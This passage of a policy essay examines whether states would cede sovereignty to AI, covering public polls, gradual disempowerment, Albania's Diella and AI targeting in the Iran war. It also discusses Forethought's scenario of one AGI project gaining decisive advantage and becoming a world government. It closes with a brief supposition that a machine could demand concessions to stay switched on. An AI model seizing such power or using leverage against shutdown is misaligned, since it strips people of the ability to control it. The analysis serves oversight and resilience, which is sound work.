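All five proposals would have states give up some freedom to avoid being ruled by machines. Even the proposals that would severely restrict sovereignty are therefore evidence against a desire to hand it over to machines. But campaigners are a biased sample, because people who doubt that anyone can make a superintelligence safe are especially unlikely to want one in charge. A government that fears its neighbour more than AI might judge differently. The stronger evidence is that the American and Chinese presidents, who disagree about regulation, both endorsed human control over military AI.

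The proposals also suggest that people don't object to permanence itself. Some campaigners would accept a restriction that a state could hardly ever escape, provided that governments enforced it. They might also accept a narrow automated tool, such as a chip that blocks large training runs, if people wrote its rules and could change them.

### What the public says

Surveys have asked about world government, about AI in politics and about the risks of AI, but seldom about all three together. *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* (Ghassim and Pauli, 2024) reports a survey experiment that asked people in 17 countries whether they would support a world government. Each person read a randomly assigned description of it, which might say, for example, that it would be democratic or that it would deal only with global issues. Because of the random assignment, any large difference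 in support comes from the wording and not from differences between the people answering.

Both features increased support, and majorities in most of the countries, though notably not in the United States, favoured a world government that had them. An automated authority could have the second feature if its mandate covered only aggression or dangerous weapons, but it could hardly have the first if voters could never change its rules. A worldwide average matters little here because the most sceptical public was in the United States, whose consent is indispensable.

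Many Europeans have seemed willing to replace some politicians with AI. In 2021, IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of national legislators and giving those seats to an AI with access to voters' data. In Europe, 51 per cent were in favour. In Spain, 66 per cent supported the idea, while 69 per cent of British respondents opposed it. Outside Europe, 75 per cent in China supported it and 60 per cent in the United States opposed it.

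If the survey's sample was divided evenly among the countries, each had about 250 respondents and a margin of error of about six points, so Estonia's 56 per cent in favour and Germany's 54 per cent against are both compatible with an even split. The question also concerned only some seats in a national parliament, which a later parliament could take back, and many people may have used their answers to complain about politicians. In 2019, when the same university asked Europeans about letting an AI make important decisions about running their country, only a quarter were in favour. The two surveys did not cover all the same countries, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the answers depend heavily on the wording.

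Fear of AI is easier to document. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 per cent of American adults hold that view, while 8 per cent think development is too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Because that figure combines two levels of concern, it may make the concern look more intense than it is. People with this fear might well support an authority over AI, but that is a poor reason to expect them to support one run by AI.

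### From support to ratification

Public support for a treaty does not guarantee ratification. In 1999 polls, about four in five Americans favoured the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The Senate, which must approve treaties by two-thirds of the senators present, voted 51 to 48 against it. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block a treaty, and they may represent far less than a third of the population.

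Majority support can also disappear once people learn the details. In early 2005, polls found that more than 60 per cent of French voters with an opinion favoured the European Union's proposed constitution. After a campaign about what the text would mean for jobs and public services, almost 55 per cent voted no. Approval for an automated authority would be harder to win, because opponents could point out that voters would never be able to reverse the decision.

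But public opposition does not always prevent a transfer of power. Most Germans told pollsters in the 1990s that they did not want to give up the Deutschmark. Their parliament still approved the Maastricht Treaty, which provided for a common European currency, by 543 votes to 17 in December 1992. The main parties supported the treaty, and German law required no referendum. The German constitutional court's Lisbon judgment probably means that the country would need a popular vote before it surrendered its statehood, so public opinion would matter more in that decision.

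Opinion polls are most informative when the law requires a referendum and voters know what they are being asked to approve. Otherwise, they mainly help a government judge how much it would risk by going ahead. Polls do not account for the fact that a permanent grant can be proposed again after a rejection but cannot be reversed once approved. Suppose two countries each have a 30 per cent chance of approving a grant in any round, and both must approve in the same round. The chance of success is 9 per cent in one round but about 38 per cent over five independent rounds. A low chance of acceptance today is therefore less reassuring if governments keep reviving the proposal.

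### What could change these positions

A disaster is the most obvious possibility, but its effect would depend on whom people blamed. If a small group used AI to make a pathogen that killed millions, many governments would want stronger policing everywhere, and Torres's argument for a supersingleton would gain supporters. If an AI system caused the deaths by itself, the same governments would probably trust machines less. The much smaller break-in at Hugging Face led to calls for human control. If each superpower blamed the other, a disaster could speed up the race.

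Parity between the United States and China would remove the leader's main reason to refuse. It would also make the threat more equal, which Parent found to be a condition for voluntary unions. But both governments would have to recognise that they were level. The MIRI researchers estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause, while Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. Officials could therefore disagree about how close the race is, depending on whether they compare models or chips. As parity approached, the leader might prefer sabotage or a final sprint to a bargain, and the follower might wait for better terms.

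Proven reliability would answer the strongest objection to an automated authority, and many opponents of superintelligence say they are waiting for it. According to the 2026 conference version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support. They would then allow it to be developed, but letting it govern would be a much larger step.

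Better methods would make both the authority and the race safer. Suppose they raised the authority's chance of working from 60 to 90 per cent and cut the chance of catastrophe in the race from 40 to 10 per cent. On the earlier figures, an evenly matched rival would be no keener than before, because the lowest chance of success it would accept also rises from 60 to 90 per cent. A laggard would be keener, because its threshold rises only from 36 to 54 per cent. The leader would refuse with or without these improvements.

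Reliable AI would also make it easier for states to keep commitments that stop short of giving up sovereignty. If engineers could prove that a machine would enforce a treaty faithfully for decades, they could probably also build national AI agents that would not break a treaty, and let rival states verify this. Governments could then get much of the security they wanted from these agents while keeping their armies and their right to leave the treaty.

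## Recognise a handover that nobody voted for

Governments that would never permanently sign away their powers could still lose them to automated systems. They might come to rely on these systems so heavily that they could no longer govern without them, or a single AI project might become so powerful that every other state had to submit to it. No parliament would vote on a transfer of sovereignty in either case, so a government could easily miss the last moment when it still had a choice.

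### Reliance, one task at a time

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their states even if no AI system tried to seize power. States serve their populations partly because of elections and partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI systems produced most of a country's wealth, its government would have less reason to educate its citizens or give them a say. Some oil-rich states already behave this way because they hardly need to tax anyone. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders, which limits what a government can do to its people, and automated forces would remove that limit.

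Officials would have good reasons for each step, since the machines might be cheaper, faster and less corrupt than the people they replaced. Competition would push them further. Kulveit and colleagues expect a country that kept relying on people for defence or regulation to fall behind rivals that automated. Citizens of the automated countries might still vote, and would "nominally" be sovereign, while AI systems drafted the laws, advised politicians on them and carried them out.

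The early steps may be easy to reverse. Suppose a tax office has 1,000 caseworkers and automates 100 of their jobs each year, and that each remaining caseworker can train one recruit a year. If the office changes its mind after five years, the remaining 500 can restore the full staff in a year. After nine years, the remaining 100 would need more than three years. After ten, nobody is left to teach the work, although the tenth step was no bigger than the first. In practice, the office could lose the ability to reverse course sooner, because young people stop learning a job once they expect a machine to take it over.

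Attempts to repair the damage can increase the dependence. If wages collapsed, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for their living, and the state would no longer need their taxes.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. A pause in progress would affect how far the process goes, but it would not bring back the caseworkers, and a state can depend completely on a system that has stopped improving.

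### Albania's minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister who would free public procurement from corruption. Taken literally, this would be a small handover of state power to a machine, but more than a year later it had not happened. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government page from November 2026, quotes Rama saying that Albania was ready to start building its new electronic procurement system. Diella is to oversee the writing of technical specifications and the evaluation of bids, but people will still make the decisions. Rama has also announced a second assistant, Gjoni, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

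Diella's title is therefore a poorer guide to its power than how the new system works. Rama said that companies would no longer have to collect documents to make a bid, because Diella would draw on more than 40 public registers. This would save a great deal of work, but once officials and companies had forgotten the paper procedure, a fault in Diella could stop public purchasing altogether.

The people who maintain the software might gain more power than the software. 24 Orë's *“Diella”, ministrja virtuale kundër korrupsionit, u krijua nga një agjenci nën hetim* relays a report by the investigative network OCCRP that Diella's creator, a government agency, was under investigation over rigged tenders. *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (Sula, 2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. An investigation doesn't prove guilt, but anyone who could secretly adjust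 how Diella scored bids could rig a tender and blame the software.

### Choosing targets in Iran

The American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, relied much more heavily on AI. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the military used Palantir's Maven Smart System. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It then helped commanders rank targets and suggested which unit should attack each one and with what weapon. After a strike, it could process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Commanders had previously consulted eight or nine separate systems.

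On the first day of the campaign, a missile hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The accounts agree that American intelligence still listed the site as military, but they differ on AI's role. According to Klare, a preliminary assessment by US Central Command found that the school had gone onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, although officials told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blame human analysts, who missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images. They think the site was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* also treats human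 error as the key factor, and describes Anthropic's model Claude, which the military used with Maven in the wider campaign, as unlikely to be the main cause.

The Pentagon had not published its investigation by late September, so outsiders can't be sure of the cause. The evidence favours human error, but the response still increased the military's reliance on AI. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting, says that the military and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven so that it could re-examine old intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts tell civilian buildings from military ones. The military also strengthened its procedures for reviewing planned targets. The reforms are sensible, since an internet search could have found the school. But an analyst who uses Maven both to choose and to check a target has less independent information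 for catching Maven's mistakes.

The military had also discarded a human safeguard before the war. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that in 2025 the Trump administration ended a programme that called for mapping civilians' locations before an attack. Allam attributes this to a political preference for aggression over accountability. A state can therefore lose the skills it would need as a fallback for reasons unrelated to AI.

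Officials say commanders still decide on every strike. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress human approval might not ensure control. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, fears that approval could become "a mere formality" because people tend to trust the machine. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. If one officer spent half an hour reviewing each target, the reviews would take 170 hours a day, which 15 officers could cover in 12-hour shifts. Careful review was therefore possible at the average pace if the military assigned enough people and gave them time.

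Military AI's benefits are also less certain than its speed. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early military AI in Somalia had reduced harm. The Pentagon could still use Maven less, and it has already changed suppliers. After Anthropic refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the Pentagon barred the company and recruited others, including OpenAI, to replace it. Giving up fast targeting would be harder, because commanders now treat it as an advantage over the enemy.

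### How slowly institutions change

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will change more slowly and so set the pace of its effects on society. For example, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. They see institutions as an important source of stability but insist that they need serious reform. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi likewise deny that artificial general intelligence (AGI) promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

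Albania and the Iran war both fit this view. Albania gave its machine a ministry in a day but was still preparing to build the procurement system 14 months later. Maven began in 2017 as a way to sort drone footage and took nine years to reach its role in the Iran war. A government that watches for dependence should therefore have time to respond, at least in ordinary administration.

But slow adoption can still end in dependence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. Countries took decades to electrify, and no modern government could now function without electricity. But relying on electricity takes no decisions away from officials, whereas an AI system could decide who wins a contract or which building to bomb. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.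 A resilient ministry would have to be able to carry on when its AI system fails.

### When one project wins

A victory by one AI project could leave much less time. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note published as work in progress, explains how the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone founding one:

1. The project has to decide what specification its AI will follow. By default, its governing board has the last word, including on any later changes.
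2. If the AI then improves fast enough, the project gains a decisive strategic advantage. It might automate almost the whole economy, build an army and disarm other powers without bloodshed.
3. The project could give power back, for example by publishing its models, but nobody could make it do so.

Forethought says that whether this happens depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how far one project can get without outside help. A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and take it over. If a single government led the project, other states might threaten war or withhold essential chipmaking components until they got access to the model. This would be harder to do to a group of governments that controlled the whole chip supply chain.

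Forethought nevertheless thinks this danger makes a multilateral project more desirable, because several governments could resist one member that turned authoritarian. It would therefore accept a project that outsiders find harder to stop in return for a lower risk of dictatorship. It favours a coalition of democracies over a global vote, partly because the United States would be unlikely to give up so much power to the whole world. It adds that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion multiplies it only about tenfold. This may be a reasonable way to compare the diversity of views inside the project, but it is a poor measure of consent, since most of humanity would still not have consented.

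Countries in the coalition would have fixed, weighted votes. Otherwise a member could gain power by increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. If two countries began with 100 million voters each and one added 900 million, it would hold 91 per cent of the votes.

### A temporary government for the project

Forethought would also make the project's governance explicitly temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years. It argues that people will design a better world government once they have had more time to think and have advanced AI to help them. It cites Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, as a precedent.

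Intelsat began in 1964 under interim agreements that gave the American company Comsat about 61 per cent of the votes. The members planned to replace these with permanent agreements by January 1970, but the interim terms stayed in force until February 1973. The permanent agreements capped any member's voting share at 40 per cent. Intelsat is an encouraging example because its leading member gave up majority control, though three years later than planned.

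The United States had reasons to compromise over Intelsat that an AGI project might not have. It needed other countries to build ground stations and send their calls through the satellites, and European governments could develop satellites of their own. A project with a decisive strategic advantage would need nobody's cooperation, and its leading members would benefit from delay if the interim terms continued whenever talks failed. The founders could write the deadline into the AI's specification, so that the AI stopped taking the board's orders on a fixed date unless the members had agreed on new terms. But the board could remove that rule if it could change the specification on its own.

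States outside the project would receive major benefits from AGI and credible reassurances that the project would not violate their sovereignty. Forethought argues that they might otherwise steal the model, cut corners on safety to catch up or attack the project. It doesn't explain how to make the reassurances credible, the problem Patell and Guest found so hard to solve for the United States. Forethought is also reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power, so China would have to rely on those reassurances.

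A victorious project would at first be a government run by people who controlled a powerful AI. It could later become an automated authority if its board came to rely on the AI in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### When yielding counts as acceptance

John Locke held that a person who travels on a country's roads tacitly consents to its government. David Hume replied in 1748 that one might as well say a man consents to a ship captain's authority by staying aboard, even if others carried him on while he slept and he could leave only by jumping into the ocean. A state that keeps using a system it cannot do without is in the same position as that man. Continued use shows that a state accepts the system's authority only if the state could bear the consequences of leaving.

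A state can be said to accept a transfer of power if someone with the authority to approve it does so, knowing roughly what the state is giving up and having a tolerable alternative. When power shifts through reliance on automation, that knowledge tends to be missing. A hundred officials may each approve one sensible piece of automation without anyone approving the total. A legislature could correct this by voting every few years on whether to keep the automation as a whole, as long as the state can still reverse it.

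If one project wins, states outside it tend to have no real alternative to its rule. The founding members would accept the arrangement by joining. An outside state would also accept it if it negotiated early, while it could still withhold chip components or back a rival project. A state that gave in after the project had become unbeatable would be submitting, even if nobody threatened it. Submitting might be rational, as it would be for Earth under Klaatu's ultimatum, but it would give the project no moral claim to obedience. A treaty that the project obtained by threatening force would also be void in law.

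### Signs an observer could check

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence across whole societies, for instance by tracking AI's share of national income and the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. A legislator or auditor also needs questions to ask about a single system.

| Question | The state could probably still go back | Going back may already cost too much |
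|---|---|---|
| Does a manual fallback exist? | Trained staff, usable records and legal authority to work without the system | A written plan that relies on staff who have left |
| Has anyone exercised it? | Regular drills on real work, some of them unannounced | No drills, or drills that still use the system's data |
| Who can change the specification? | Named officials who answer to the legislature and record every change | The supplier alone, another government or the system itself |
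| What would a week without the system cost? | Overtime and delays | Unpaid pensions, empty hospitals or an undefended border |

The second question is the easiest to neglect, because a fallback decays when nobody uses it. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, then brought the requirement back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation. It could bring the requirement back because some people still knew how to teach the skill.

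Where people have to approve a system's recommendations, an inspector can also test whether they catch its mistakes. The inspector could mix 20 known errors into a training exercise and count how many the reviewers caught. If the reviewers approved nearly all the errors, their approval would be a formality, even if the rules gave them the final decision.

When a project is close to victory, the most useful question is whether its board can change the specification of the AI's goals without the other members' consent. Observers should also find out whether any outside state can still withhold something the project needs. Once the board can change the goals alone and no outside state can withhold anything essential, the other governments have little left to bargain with.

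An outage can disrupt a service for much longer than the outage itself lasts. Suppose a benefits office receives 20,000 claims a week and its staff can handle 2,000 by hand. A week without the system leaves a backlog of 18,000. If the repaired system can process 2,000 more claims a week than arrive, the office needs another nine weeks to catch up. An auditor who repeated this calculation every year could see dependence growing well before it became irreversible. The calculation also gives a rough idea of how much anyone able to switch the system off could demand for leaving it on, whether a supplier, a foreign government that licenses the model, or the machine itself.
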